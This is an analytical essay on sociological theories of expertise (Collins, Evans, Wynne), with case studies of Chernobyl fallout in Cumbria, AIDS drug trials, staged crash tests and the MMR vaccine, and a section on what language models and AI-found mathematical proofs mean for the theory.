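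The first imitation games tested colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives talking with people who see colours normally, so they should be able to pass as one of them if language is enough. Perfect pitch is rare, and most people have spent little time among those who talk about hearing notes this way, so someone who lacks it should find it hard to pretend. If everybody passed, the game would show only that the judges asked easy questions. Collins (2024) cites this work in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* to support the claim that deep enough immersion in a group's language can make a person indistinguishable, in the game, from someone who has also shared its practices.

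In 2007 Collins and Evans tested blind people, expecting to find the point at which language is no longer enough. They write that they were "genuinely surprised" not to find it. The method later grew into a project to compare whole societies, funded by a European Research Council grant of €2.26 million from 2011 to 2016.

In the gravitational-wave tests, Collins and others answered technical questions while trying to pass as physicists in the field. *Nature* reported his success in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and he passed again about ten years later. He had followed the field since the early 1970s and been deeply immersed in it since the mid-1990s, so his success is weak evidence of how much talking with experts an ordinary official or campaigner would need.

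A pass is also hard to interpret, because it consists of judges failing to find a difference. If each judge has a 70 per cent chance of picking out the pretender, five or fewer out of ten judges will be right about 15 per cent of the time, and the pretender will appear to have passed. The result also depends on the judges' questions, since a judge who asks only about textbook physics will miss pretenders whom a more inventive judge would catch.

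The imitation game also cannot easily show that people who pass it learned from language alone. Collins had walked around laboratories and looked at the apparatus, and blind people handle the same cups and climb the same stairs as everyone else. Collins and Evans concede that a proper test would need people who had learned purely from talk, and that such people are rare. A failure also proves little unless the person had every chance to learn the language. The game better supports the modest claim that people can learn to discuss a practice convincingly without taking part in it.

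### Talk without practice

Philosophers who study skill have objected that this is not understanding. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle can learn everything cyclists say about balance and still lack the experience the words describe. Evan Selinger made a version of this objection with Hubert Dreyfus, who became famous for arguing that computers could not be intelligent because they have no bodies.

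The argument centred on a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, but Sacks reported that she spoke fluently. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had used her as a counterexample to Dreyfus. According to Collins and Evans, Dreyfus and Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this was crucial. Collins thought it more remarkable that so little bodily experience had been enough for her to speak fluently.

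Collins answers by distinguishing the group from the individual. A language about chairs exists only because most of its speakers can sit down. Lions, whose knees bend differently, would never have developed it. But Collins argued that if a lion cub could learn to talk, people could raise it to recognise chairs and talk about them as humans do, although it could never use one. Collins and Evans add that an individual who knows only the talk still depends on those who practise, and that without contact with them the person's language would decay or become distorted.

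They also conjecture, much more boldly, that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle become so fluent that no test of language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. They now think this "strong interactional hypothesis" needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect brain development, and they admit that Sacks's account is not a reliable foundation. When research by Ribeiro suggested that people more immersed in the practical side of a job understood it better, Collins answered that such people also hear more of the talk. That is probably true, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since practice and talk nearly always come together in ordinary life.

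The dispute is partly over the word "understanding", which Collins and Evans define as something that shows in conversation. They agree that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it, but they claim that someone who has learned only the language can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner. Public decisions depend on this claim, and the Imitation Game does not test it. A judge in the game usually knows what a physicist would say, but a committee deciding whether to build a four-kilometre detector needs to know whether it will work. A person can sound exactly like the physicists and still be wrong about that.

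### Machines that contribute without belonging

Collins has criticised artificial intelligence for decades, arguing that people become experts through socialisation, which means living among those who already know. He accepts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come closer to this than earlier programs did, because they absorb human language instead of following rules a programmer wrote. But he argues that they absorb it from the internet, which mixes trustworthy sources with cranky ones. A child, by contrast, learns what words mean in a family that uses them consistently, and a scientist learns in a small group that is careful about whom it admits.

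Collins and Thorne expect the effects to be worst at the frontier of research, where new ideas first circulate in speech and little has been written down. They think models seem to grow cleverer largely because people keep writing down solutions that the models then absorb. To test this, in April 2025 they changed the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which one box hides a car and two hide goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car, and a contestant who wants a goat does better by not switching. All 20 models they asked recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers they counted considered that the survivors might want the goat.

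The comparison was not quite even. Of the 14 people who replied, Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no reason for their answer and two who disputed the original puzzle, but they made no such exclusions for the models. Still, none of the 20 noticed something that most people would find obvious. Collins and Thorne expected later models to get it right once the puzzle had been published and discussed.

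Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested something closer to public advice. They gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers on gravitational waves and instructed it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked its answers to six basic questions, along with those of the ordinary ChatGPT. The fringe version's answers were fluent and detailed but scored no more than 2 out of 10, while the ordinary version scored between 6 and 10. Because the fringe version was instructed to rely on those papers, the experiment shows how easily someone could build a misleading adviser. It does not show that a model without such instructions cannot distinguish good physics from bad, and the ordinary version's marks suggest that it usually can on settled questions. The researchers add that the non-physicists among them could not have spotted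 the difference unaided, which is surprising because the group includes Collins, who had twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist.

Collins and Thorne accept that computers can add to knowledge in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress means working through set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They say such work needs time and resources but no creativity.

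In November 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials that take *n* yes-or-no inputs and give a value between 0 and 1. If the value varies by a fixed amount across the inputs, then some single input must have at least a certain influence on it, and that minimum depends on the polynomial's degree but not on *n*. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result limits what quantum computers can gain on yes-or-no questions. On most inputs, a quantum computer can have at most a polynomial advantage over an ordinary one in how much of the input it has to read. In 2019 he had written about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be mistaken. The start-up PSI reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system found the proof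 by running a model from the AI company Anthropic, and that a complete version exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

Collins could reply that mathematics is hypernormal. Mathematicians do agree almost perfectly on what counts as a proof, but they don't agree on how to find one, and routine work alone does not settle an open conjecture as it would a set puzzle. Later the same month, OpenAI's AI settled how fast anyone can multiply large tables of numbers. The number of steps for two *n*-by-*n* tables grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, and no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If mathematics counts as hypernormal, the claim that hypernormal science needs no creativity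 is false, because mathematics includes some of the most inventive work people do.

He could also say that the intelligence is still in the humans. People did pose the conjecture, see why it mattered and write the mathematics the model learned from, but the same would be true of a graduate student who found the proof. No human had written down the proof, so the model cannot have improved by absorbing it.

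Collins's 2024 paper already contains a third answer. He points out that if thinking better than people in some respects were enough, artificial intelligence would have arrived with the slide rule. On this view, the system that proved the conjecture is a superb instrument. But a slide rule does not find proofs that its users had failed to find. Calling the system an instrument also creates a problem for his theory. Collins and Evans defined contributory expertise as enough skill to add to a field, and Collins later defined an expert as someone whom a specialist community has socialised. Nearly the same people meet both definitions, because hardly anyone adds to a science without spending years among scientists. The system meets the first definition but, by Collins's own account of how models learn, fails the second. If he keeps socialisation as the definition, he has to accept that something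 other than an expert can do an expert's work.

The change matters less for public decisions than for the theory. Nobody has to trust the system that produced this proof, because a computer can check the Lean version step by step. A minister who asks how long fallout will stay in a hillside has no such check and must rely on the adviser's sense of which evidence to take seriously. Years among other specialists are a good reason to trust that sense, but not the only possible one. *Rethinking Expertise* also lists track record among the signs outsiders can use to recognise an expert, and a machine could build up a track record without belonging to any community.

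## Four disputes on which the argument was tested

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British government scientists expected fallout in the hills where sheep grazed to be a problem for about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended only in 2012. Collins and Evans use this case and that of AIDS activists in San Francisco to argue that officials sometimes involve too few people in a technical decision, and they use two staged crashes to argue that officials sometimes involve too many. They say readers might suspect a political motive if every case led them to recommend more participation, so they find it reassuring that their theory can support either more participation or less. The dispute over the MMR vaccine barely appears in their 2002 paper, though they have since said that it helped to prompt the argument.

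### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Politicians and scientists dismissed the effects as negligible. Then the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells (open hills) with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms across the country, with a fifth of all British sheep.

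The three-week estimate was reasonable only if the grass stayed clean. A lamb loses half its caesium about every twelve days, so on clean grass a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in a week, and one that started above 3,000 would do so in three. The scientists were relying on research into lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. Upland soil is acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in it, so the grass took it up again and the lambs went on eating it.

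Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on long interviews with the hill farmers. They knew how to run sheep on a fell, and the official advice often made no sense to them. Scientists told them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass while caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the extra animals would reduce it to "a desert in days". Losing that grass would also weaken the ewes that had to produce the next year's lambs. One farmer recalled an official who talked of feeding the sheep imported fodder and mentioned straw, which the farmer had never known a sheep to eat.

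The clearest example is an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on plots of fellside at different concentrations and compared the sheep on each plot with sheep on untreated land. They fenced the sheep in to keep them on their plots. Farmers warned that sheep that normally roamed the open fell would lose condition behind fences and spoil the results. The scientists ignored them and later quietly gave up the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

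Collins and Evans therefore read the case as a meeting of two groups of specialists, only one of them certified. Wynne's article gives this reading plenty of support. Although he calls the farmers "laypeople", he also describes them as a specialist community that passes its craft between generations by word of mouth and apprenticeship. Wynne hardly differs from Collins and Evans on what the farmers knew about sheep.

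Collins and Evans overstate the farmers' expertise in one respect. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on "mildly radioactive grassland", because the Sellafield nuclear plant (formerly Windscale) had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. But nobody can see or smell caesium, and hardly anyone had measured it on the high fells before Chernobyl, so the farmers could not have learned how it behaves there from the daily work that taught them about sheep.

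So no farmer could have corrected the ministry's worst mistake, which was about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known caesium would persist in the uplands and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who thought more like physicists, ignored them. Wynne treats the history of this earlier research as too tangled to settle. But if the ecologists remembered correctly, officials had listened to the wrong certified scientists, and including the farmers would not have solved that problem.

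The farmers also disputed where the caesium came from. The persistent contamination lay in a crescent of hills close to Sellafield, and many farmers suspected the plant. Scientists answered that they could tell the two sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises as the material ages because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio would be about ten to one for material from Sellafield and about two to one for fresh fallout from Chernobyl. They said the hills had the Chernobyl "fingerprint". Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957.

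The farmers had therefore been partly right. When Wynne's interviewers asked why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire, because they were judging the new claim by how the same institutions had behaved before. They also asked the ministry for measurements from the fell tops before Chernobyl, which any scientist would want for comparison. The ministry referred them to a document containing only later measurements, and then to earlier ones from the coast. Watching scientists at work did not increase their trust either. One farmer saw 13 or 14 sheep fail a radiation check, and then saw the person doing the monitoring test them again and get the number down to three.

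Few farmers said any of this in public. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, recalls one whose brother worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. Blaming the plant meant turning on an employer that his family and neighbours depended on, but other farmers he knew, who lived further away, were sure the plant was to blame. He told Wynne openly that he was torn, which a survey would probably have recorded as a "don't know".

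Collins and Evans count the farmers' suspicion as local discrimination, one more ability on their list. Wynne thinks people's relationships explain what they are ready to believe and say, and he denies that his quarrel with Collins and Evans is about how much expertise lay people have. Wynne's account fits this case better. Even if the ministry had followed all the farmers' advice on grazing, they would still not have believed what it said about Sellafield, and crediting them with knowledge of sheep would not by itself have changed that.

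Collins and Evans have also come to doubt part of the evidence. In *Virtual diversity revisited* (2025), Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo say they are uneasy about taking the farmers' deep resentment on trust, because Wynne tends to "represent clients" and does not give the scientists' side. The complaint is fair, since the study was built on interviews with farmers. Nisbet, who worked on the problem as a radiation-protection specialist, gives much the same account of the early years but relies heavily on Wynne for it. Nisbet adds that the farmers later came to trust some scientists from a local research institute, who stayed on the farms for days at a time and were frank about what they did not know. The farmers still distrusted the ministry in London.

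The end of the restrictions does not fit a neat division between technical and political questions. In 1997 Nisbet and others discussed alternatives with farmers and other interested groups, including a slow-release capsule that would reduce the caesium a sheep absorbed. The farmers and other groups rejected many of the options, partly because treatment would harm the image of upland lamb as a natural product. For years most of those involved preferred to go on checking every animal before sale, because buyers trusted the checks. The Food Standards Agency then shifted its assessment from the amount of caesium in the meat to the dose received by the people who ate the most. It found that this dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Specialists could calculate the dose, but not whether shoppers would go on buying Welsh lamb. A few Welsh farmers, who knew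 their customers and also had a financial interest in sales, still feared for the lamb's reputation when the controls ended.

### AIDS activists and the rules of drug trials

The farmers' knowledge had little effect on the ministry's science. AIDS activists in the United States had much more influence, and the disagreement is about why. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by chance which patients get a new drug and which get a placebo or another treatment, then compare the groups. In the mid-1980s AIDS was usually fatal and had no effective treatment, so for many patients a trial was the only way to get a drug that might help. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of a book by the sociologist Steven Epstein, traces the conflict to the drug AZT, which a senior health official praised in September 1986 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved early the next year.

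Activists objected that trials often admitted only a narrow range of patients and barred them from taking other medicines, sometimes including those that prevented the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Researchers eventually relaxed both rules. Officials also accepted a "parallel track", through which people who could not join a trial could get some promising drugs before approval. By the mid-1990s activists were full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

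*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways in which AIDS activists made themselves credible. They learned the language and culture of medical research, and they established themselves as representatives of the people affected. They took sides in researchers' existing disputes about method. They also tied ethical arguments to scientific ones. For example, they argued that banning trial participants from taking other medicines was hard on patients and gave them a reason to lie about what they were taking, which would spoil the data.

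Collins and Evans think the first of these matters most. They say the activists had relevant experience from the start but entered the scientific core only after learning to talk to scientists. This is why Collins and Evans wanted a spokesperson for the Cumbrian farmers.

Epstein gives more weight to power. Conventional political muscle "did prove necessary at points along the way", he writes, but the activists did not win influence through it alone. The gay movement behind them already had organisations that it could turn to a new purpose. White middle-class men with money and political connections dominated the movement, and its members included doctors, scientists and teachers. Many of the women who joined had learned in the feminist health movement to question what doctors told them. Researchers were also in a weak position, since the public had expected them to solve the problem quickly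 and they had not.

The activists could speak the scientists' language and also applied pressure, so their success cannot show how far either would have taken them alone. Cumbria is a rough comparison, because the farmers' union pressed the government hard and won compensation for lost income, but the scientists still did not listen to the farmers about fences. Without a shared language, pressure seems to have won the farmers money but no say in the research. This is only one case, from another country and a different science, but it counts against the cynical view that the activists studied virology for show.

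Collins and Evans may still have described the activists' success incorrectly. In their account, outsiders enter the core by acquiring what its members already regard as competence. Epstein argues that the activists also changed what counted as competence, so that knowing how patients live with a trial became an asset in designing one. If he is right, a committee that waits until outsiders sound like scientists may leave out people who could show that its standards are too narrow. The argument about the ban on other medicines is also hard to place in either of Collins and Evans's two phases, because it was both an ethical complaint and a point about the quality of the data, and much of its strength came from that combination.

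Learning the language also has drawbacks. Collins and Evans mention the worry that scientists accepted the activists only once the activists had adopted their manner and perhaps their opinions. They also ask how far the activists represented the whole gay community, let alone everyone with AIDS. Someone who had caught the virus from a shared needle and had no doctors among their friends would have found it much harder to become fluent in immunology. Choosing participants for their command of the science brings in capable people, but it can also favour patients who were already better off.

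### Two crashes staged for an audience

On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations in England and Wales, drove a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel by rail. The flask stayed intact. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on television of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything."

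On 1 December that year, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in California. It carried 75 dummies and a full load of anti-misting kerosene. Ordinary jet fuel can form a fine mist when the tanks break open, and the mist burns fiercely. The kerosene contained an additive meant to prevent this, so that people who survived a crash would not die in the fire. But the aircraft burned almost completely, and the newspapers reported that the fuel had failed.

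Specialists disputed both of the obvious conclusions. Experts from Greenpeace pointed out that the organisers of the train crash had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the blow worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. The aircraft crash was more violent than planned, and a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. Experts from ICI, which made the additive, said that the fire was much less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have got out. Much of the fuel had not burned, and at first it had helped to cool the flames.

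So the flask's successful test may have been too easy, and the kerosene had failed one that was too hard. Collins wanted to know whether ordinary viewers could have worked this out. He showed film of the train crash to audiences of university staff and, without giving them hints, asked them to criticise the test. They always missed the features that Greenpeace's experts had noticed, although these were visible on the screen.

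Collins and Evans conclude that the organisers should not have encouraged the public to judge, because this closed the debate before specialists had time to analyse what had happened. They think that "certified experts alone", including those who worked for environmental and safety groups, would have reached a better interpretation. Some of their colleagues found this elitist. Hilary Arksey, who studied people with repetitive strain injury, had seen how much patients knew about their own condition, and thought it wrong to assume that the public could not evaluate the crashes. Collins and Evans replied that the patients were specialists in their injury, and that their knowledge is not evidence of what television viewers can see in a train crash. Their reply is good, and the film test supports it.

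It is less clear that the crashes are examples of too much participation. The viewers did not choose the speed of the train, question the engineers or vote on the result. The board set up a spectacle and told them what to think of it. Collins and Evans also admit that the public seemed to find Marshall unconvincing, which was the right response to a test that the flask's owner had designed. People did not need to understand impact mechanics to notice that he wanted a particular answer.

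The word "certified" is also odd, because the two sociologists who use it argue that certificates should not decide who takes part. In a note they acknowledge that some uncertified people know useful things about the transport of nuclear fuel, such as how radioactive particular stretches of track and sidings are. The crashes do show that someone can watch an entire test and still not know what it tested. A viewer can see why the missing rails matter once a specialist has pointed them out. But the specialists who pointed things out had their own interests, since Greenpeace opposed the nuclear industry and ICI wanted to sell its additive. A smaller group of judges would have needed to include both sorts of critic and have some way of stopping the organisers from announcing the result first.

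### Parents and the MMR vaccine

The MMR vaccine protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper on twelve children with bowel disease and developmental problems. The parents of most of these children had linked the problems to the vaccine. Investigators later exposed Wakefield's financial interests and unethical conduct, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010, long after many parents had stopped trusting the vaccine.

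Some of these parents had watched a child stop talking or withdraw soon after the injection, and felt that doctors dismissed them. The government that told them not to worry had also told them that beef was safe. Collins and Evans noticed in 2002 that officials wanted to sound certain in both cases. Many parents wanted separate vaccines for the three diseases, but the National Health Service declined to offer them.

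The parents' observations were real, but they were very weak evidence that the vaccine caused autism. Children have their first MMR injection at about the age when the signs of autism often begin to show. Suppose that 600,000 children have the injection in a year, that one in a hundred of them is autistic, and that their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the next two years. Of those 6,000 autistic children, 250 will have parents who first notice signs within a month of the injection, even if the vaccine is harmless, and who correctly remember that the injection came first.

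To find out whether the vaccine adds to that number, researchers have to compare children who had it with children who did not. In Denmark they followed more than half a million children born in the 1990s and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated. In Yokohama, diagnoses kept rising after Japan stopped using MMR in 1993. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo rely on a weaker comparison, namely that countries that adopted the vaccine saw no detectable increase in autism. Diagnoses rose in many countries then because doctors widened the definition, so trends within one country are harder to interpret than the Danish comparison. No study can rule out an effect too rare to detect, but a parent watching one child could not detect it either.

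Collins and Evans have to explain why these parents are not experience-based experts like the farmers. They had accepted that people with repetitive strain injury "surely hold some of" the keys to their illness, and a parent knows more than any epidemiologist about how a particular child has changed. But the two groups can learn different things from their experience. A farmer has seen many sheep over many years, on open ground and behind fences, and finds out when a guess about them is wrong. A parent sees one child develop once, and never sees how that child would have developed without the injection. The parent's knowledge should count when a doctor examines the child, but it doesn't put the parent in a better position than anyone else to judge whether MMR causes autism.

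In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. Measles spreads so easily that preventing outbreaks requires about 95 per cent coverage. England recorded more than 2,900 confirmed cases in 2024, the most since 2012, and the United States had more than 2,000 in 2025, the most in over thirty years. Collins and colleagues call the measles epidemics the predictable outcome of the revolt against MMR. This is fair for the children who missed their injections around 2000, many of whom were still unprotected as teenagers and adults. But coverage in England recovered to above 92 per cent by 2013–14 and then fell again, so the early scare alone cannot explain why so many young children are unprotected now.

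Collins and colleagues also blame their own field. They say they remember from taking part in the debates that scholars "led by Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne" found themselves supporting the parents who were convinced of a link with autism, and have never taken this back. They have some evidence about Wynne in Evans's notes from a workshop at Lancaster University in March 2008, which record Wynne as saying that worried parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were unreasonably dismissing them. Collins also recalls a 2010 conference panel in Tokyo, which included Wynne, as a significant moment, but he does not report what Wynne said. The published papers they cite as taking the parents' side are by people other than Jasanoff and Wynne.

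They have much less evidence about Jasanoff. They quote a Cambridge talk in which she said that expert institutions, like elected bodies, exercise political authority. The passage does not mention MMR, and a parent could accept all of it and still have a child vaccinated.

Wynne's 2008 article, though not about vaccines, makes it harder to believe that he thought the parents were right about autism. He writes there that scientists know more about technical questions within their training, and that he has never held that the public knows better than they do. Even the remark in Evans's notes does not commit him to a link between the vaccine and autism, because whether there was a link was a relevant question for a frightened parent to ask even though the answer was no.

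## Wynne's reply: disputes about meaning and not only about facts

Collins and Evans ask who has the expertise to help answer a technical question. Wynne argued in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that they start too late, because by then somebody has already chosen the question. His name for the mistake is propositionalism, which means treating public disputes as disputes only about factual claims, such as "this crop is safe to eat". He stated the argument more fully in 2008, in a reply to the science-studies scholar Darrin Durant. It has three premises:

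1. People who oppose an official decision are often disputing the choice of question, and may have no quarrel with the experts' answer.
2. Officials who call the matter a "risk issue" have already decided that risk is the only concern that counts.
3. They can then explain continued opposition only by supposing that the public does not know the science of risk or refuses to accept it.

Wynne concludes that asking how much expertise lay people have is the wrong place to start. Anyone who asks this assumes that lay people are trying to answer the experts' question, but many are objecting to the experts' question itself.

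The third premise would explain why the deficit model kept coming back. If risk is the only issue and scientists have measured it, opponents must be missing something. When lessons in science fail to win them over, officials look for another deficit. Wynne's 2006 list of these supposed deficits includes the public's failure to understand that "real" science has no ethical or social responsibility for its applications. But someone who holds geneticists partly responsible for what companies do with their work disagrees with them about responsibility, and learning more genetics would not settle that disagreement.

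Wynne overstates the premise when he writes that the risk framing "allows no other logical conclusion". An official could conclude that opponents agree with the experts about the size of the risk but are less willing to take it. But someone who has spent years calculating risks would understandably think first that opponents are ignorant.

The first premise is true of some disputes and false of others. People who opposed nuclear power because of its connection with weapons were disputing what the question should be. Parents who believed that MMR had caused their child's autism were making a factual claim, and it was wrong. Wynne allows for such cases, since he says only that public disagreements with experts are not about factual claims "alone". The case studies he uses to support the premise show that people do dispute what the question should be, but not how often they do so.

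### What every citizen is qualified to do

Much of the later confusion came from Wynne's statement in the 2003 article that "the proper participants are in principle every democratic citizen". According to Wynne, the philosopher Martin Kusch took this to mean that every citizen is qualified to help experts judge questions such as how likely a nuclear plant is to explode. Wynne replied that he had meant participants in negotiating what a public issue is about, and therefore which questions the experts should answer.

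Wynne remarks in a note that it "should not need to be said" that scientists know more about the technical questions within their training. He sums up his view by telling scientists that publics "know better than you think they do" and that "they know some salient things better than you".

The second claim is about knowledge after all. When the Cumbrian farmers said that fenced sheep would lose condition, they knew something relevant that the scientists did not, and Collins and Evans can describe this as expertise. Both sides also dislike the phrase "lay expertise". Wynne thinks it inappropriate for the citizen's part in framing. Collins, interviewed by Jomisko (2013) in *Harry's Code*, said that he had no problem with much of what Wynne says and objected only to the ideas that flow from the notion of lay expertise.

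### Wrong, or beside the point

Officials can dismiss an objection because it is false or because it is irrelevant to the issue as they have defined it. Wynne argues that in public disputes they usually conflate the two reasons, and so record an objection as mistaken when it was only irrelevant by their definition.

Imagine a regulator deciding whether to approve maize that a company has modified to survive a weedkiller. It defines the issue as whether the maize is more dangerous to eat or grow than ordinary maize. A shopper writes to complain that the company claims to know what the crop will do over the next thirty years, when nobody can know that. The regulator answers that tests have found no evidence of harm.

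This would be a good answer to someone who had predicted harm, but the shopper was complaining that companies are overconfident, which an assessment of maize doesn't cover. So the regulator reads the letter as a claim about the maize, finds no evidence for it and concludes that the shopper misunderstands the risk. Further test results are unlikely to help and may look like more overconfidence.

Wynne reports that something like this happened to real objections to genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. When people worried that institutions were exaggerating their knowledge and control, regulators treated the worry as a matter for risk assessment and handed it back to the scientists. Of the three objections discussed here, only this one fits exactly the confusion Wynne describes. Regulators treated concerns about "playing God" as private scruples, which shoppers could act on by reading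 labels. They ignored the complaint that the crops brought no benefits, because they assumed that any product a company wanted to sell must benefit society. No one was responsible for answering these last two objections in public, although no one had called them false.

Regulators sometimes have good reason to set an objection aside. A food-safety agency, for example, cannot sensibly rule on who should own seed. Wynne allows for this, since he asks only that officials give defensible reasons for leaving a concern out.

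### Research science and official science

Wynne also distinguishes science as research from science as public authority. In research, scientists investigate something and argue with one another about it. Science serves as public authority when a government or agency cites it to justify a decision. People accept it in that role partly because of the reputation of research, but Wynne thinks that scientists question their assumptions far more in research than when science serves as public authority. Following the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor, he gives three reasons: science has many specialities, scientists move between them, and they compete fiercely. An advisory panel that reports to a single ministry has fewer specialities, less movement between them and less competition.

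Wynne tells a story about this in *Strife of Brian*, an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013). Around 1980 he worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War did research together. Its energy group had published an influential study based on computer models with thousands of variables. As Wynne recalls it, the study's message was that the world needed a new nuclear power station every two days for the next fifty years. Bill Keepin, who had worked in the group, found that the models contributed nothing, because anyone with a pocket calculator could get the same results from the researchers' assumptions. Keepin and Wynne published this finding in *Nature* in 1984.

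The story shows how politicians can come to rely on a result that has little support, but it fits Wynne's larger argument badly. The researchers had made a false claim about what their models did, and a modeller with the right technical skills discovered that it was false. Wynne himself calls the exercise "straightforward science".

It also counts against Wynne's "inverse law of reflexivity", which holds that the more power people have in a situation, the less they examine their own assumptions. People who depend on an institution have to think about whether to believe it and what they might lose by doing so, as the farmer with a brother at Sellafield did. Powerful institutions can often leave other people to live with such contradictions. But Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist with great influence on American science policy, had strongly supported the energy study and was using it to persuade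 the Reagan White House that the institute was worth keeping. Even so, he sent Keepin and Wynne's critique to other scientists for review, found nothing wrong with it and backed them. Wynne tells Antonsen and Nilsen that this was a great example of integrity.

Durant (2008), in *Accounting for expertise*, objected to the law's picture of experts and lay people. He argued that research on the public understanding of science, Wynne's included, had replaced one gap between the two groups with another. The research no longer set experts apart by their understanding, but it portrayed lay people as reflecting on their assumptions and experts as not doing so. Durant called the new gap "ontological", meaning that it concerns what the two groups are and not just what they know. He also noticed, as Wynne reports, that Wynne sometimes describes members of the public as thinking everything through and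 sometimes as merely following the norms around them.

Wynne denies that lay people are reflective by nature. He says the difference depends on circumstances, and that everybody relies on habit because nobody can go back to first principles all the time. On this view, a government scientist who retired to a house beside a waste dump might soon become more reflective. That answers Durant's charge about what Wynne believes, but it does not establish the law. Wynne drew it from disputes in which officials used science to assert authority over people with little power. A fairer test would include cases like the battery additive AD-X2, whose maker had allies in Congress powerful enough to get a government scientist removed from his job for a time. If the law holds, the maker and his allies examined their assumptions less than the scientists did.

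### Framing as politics

Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, answered Wynne by assigning framing, or deciding what an issue is about, to the political phase. They described the ability he credits to every citizen as "sociality", a general human quality. This leaves their scheme intact, because if framing takes no special skill, every citizen can do it and the technical phase can still belong to people with expertise. Wynne replied that he would accept the word "sociality" if citizens had anywhere to exercise the ability. In his view, officials have defined so many matters as scientific that little remains for citizens to negotiate.

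Collins told Jomisko that the replies by Wynne and Jasanoff "hardly seemed worth answering" and were "just political bellowings". Wynne's later article partly supports this complaint about tone. In a long note, Wynne finds "fundamental elements of identity" between the official refusal to recognise citizens' concerns and the Nazi camps, although he grants that the refusal is less deliberate, violent and total. But Collins's answer to Wynne was weak. When Jomisko put to him Wynne's view that ordinary people should be involved in policy, Collins said that they already are, whenever they vote, but an election every four or five years is a poor way to decide what an assessment of genetically modified maize should cover.

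The 2016 paper with Weinel contains a better answer. Collins and colleagues quote Wynne's sentence about every democratic citizen and accept it for what they call political framing, or deciding what questions and priorities the technical work should serve. They separate this from technical formulation, or working out what kinds of expertise the question calls for, which they would leave to experts in the field, helped by social scientists who understand how science works. They assume that nobody in Cumbria had a political reason for wanting the sheep to stay radioactive. On their account, the scientists made a technical mistake by formulating the problem as one about isotopes, soil and vegetation, when they needed to consider the whole ecology of sheep farming on contaminated pasture.

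The distinction works well for the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Its owner planned to sink it in the Atlantic, but campaigners forced the company to dispose of it on land. According to Collins and colleagues, everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage. Someone could accept this and still think nobody should use the sea as a dump. Collins and colleagues consider that a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody disguises it as an estimate of pollution. Wynne mostly criticises officials for presenting values as science, but campaigners can do it too.

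Collins and colleagues admit that framing and formulation affect each other. A government that puts jobs ahead of health will call in different experts from one that puts health first. Outsiders may also need political pressure to make scientists reformulate a problem, as Collins and colleagues think happened with the AIDS activists.

### Choices that come up during the work

This answer would be enough if citizens could finish the framing before the specialists started. Wynne denies that they can, and his best evidence is the assessment of GM crops. The European Commission sets the terms on which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses a crop, but as Wynne explained to Antonsen and Nilsen, EFSA's scientists still have to make several choices that the science does not determine.

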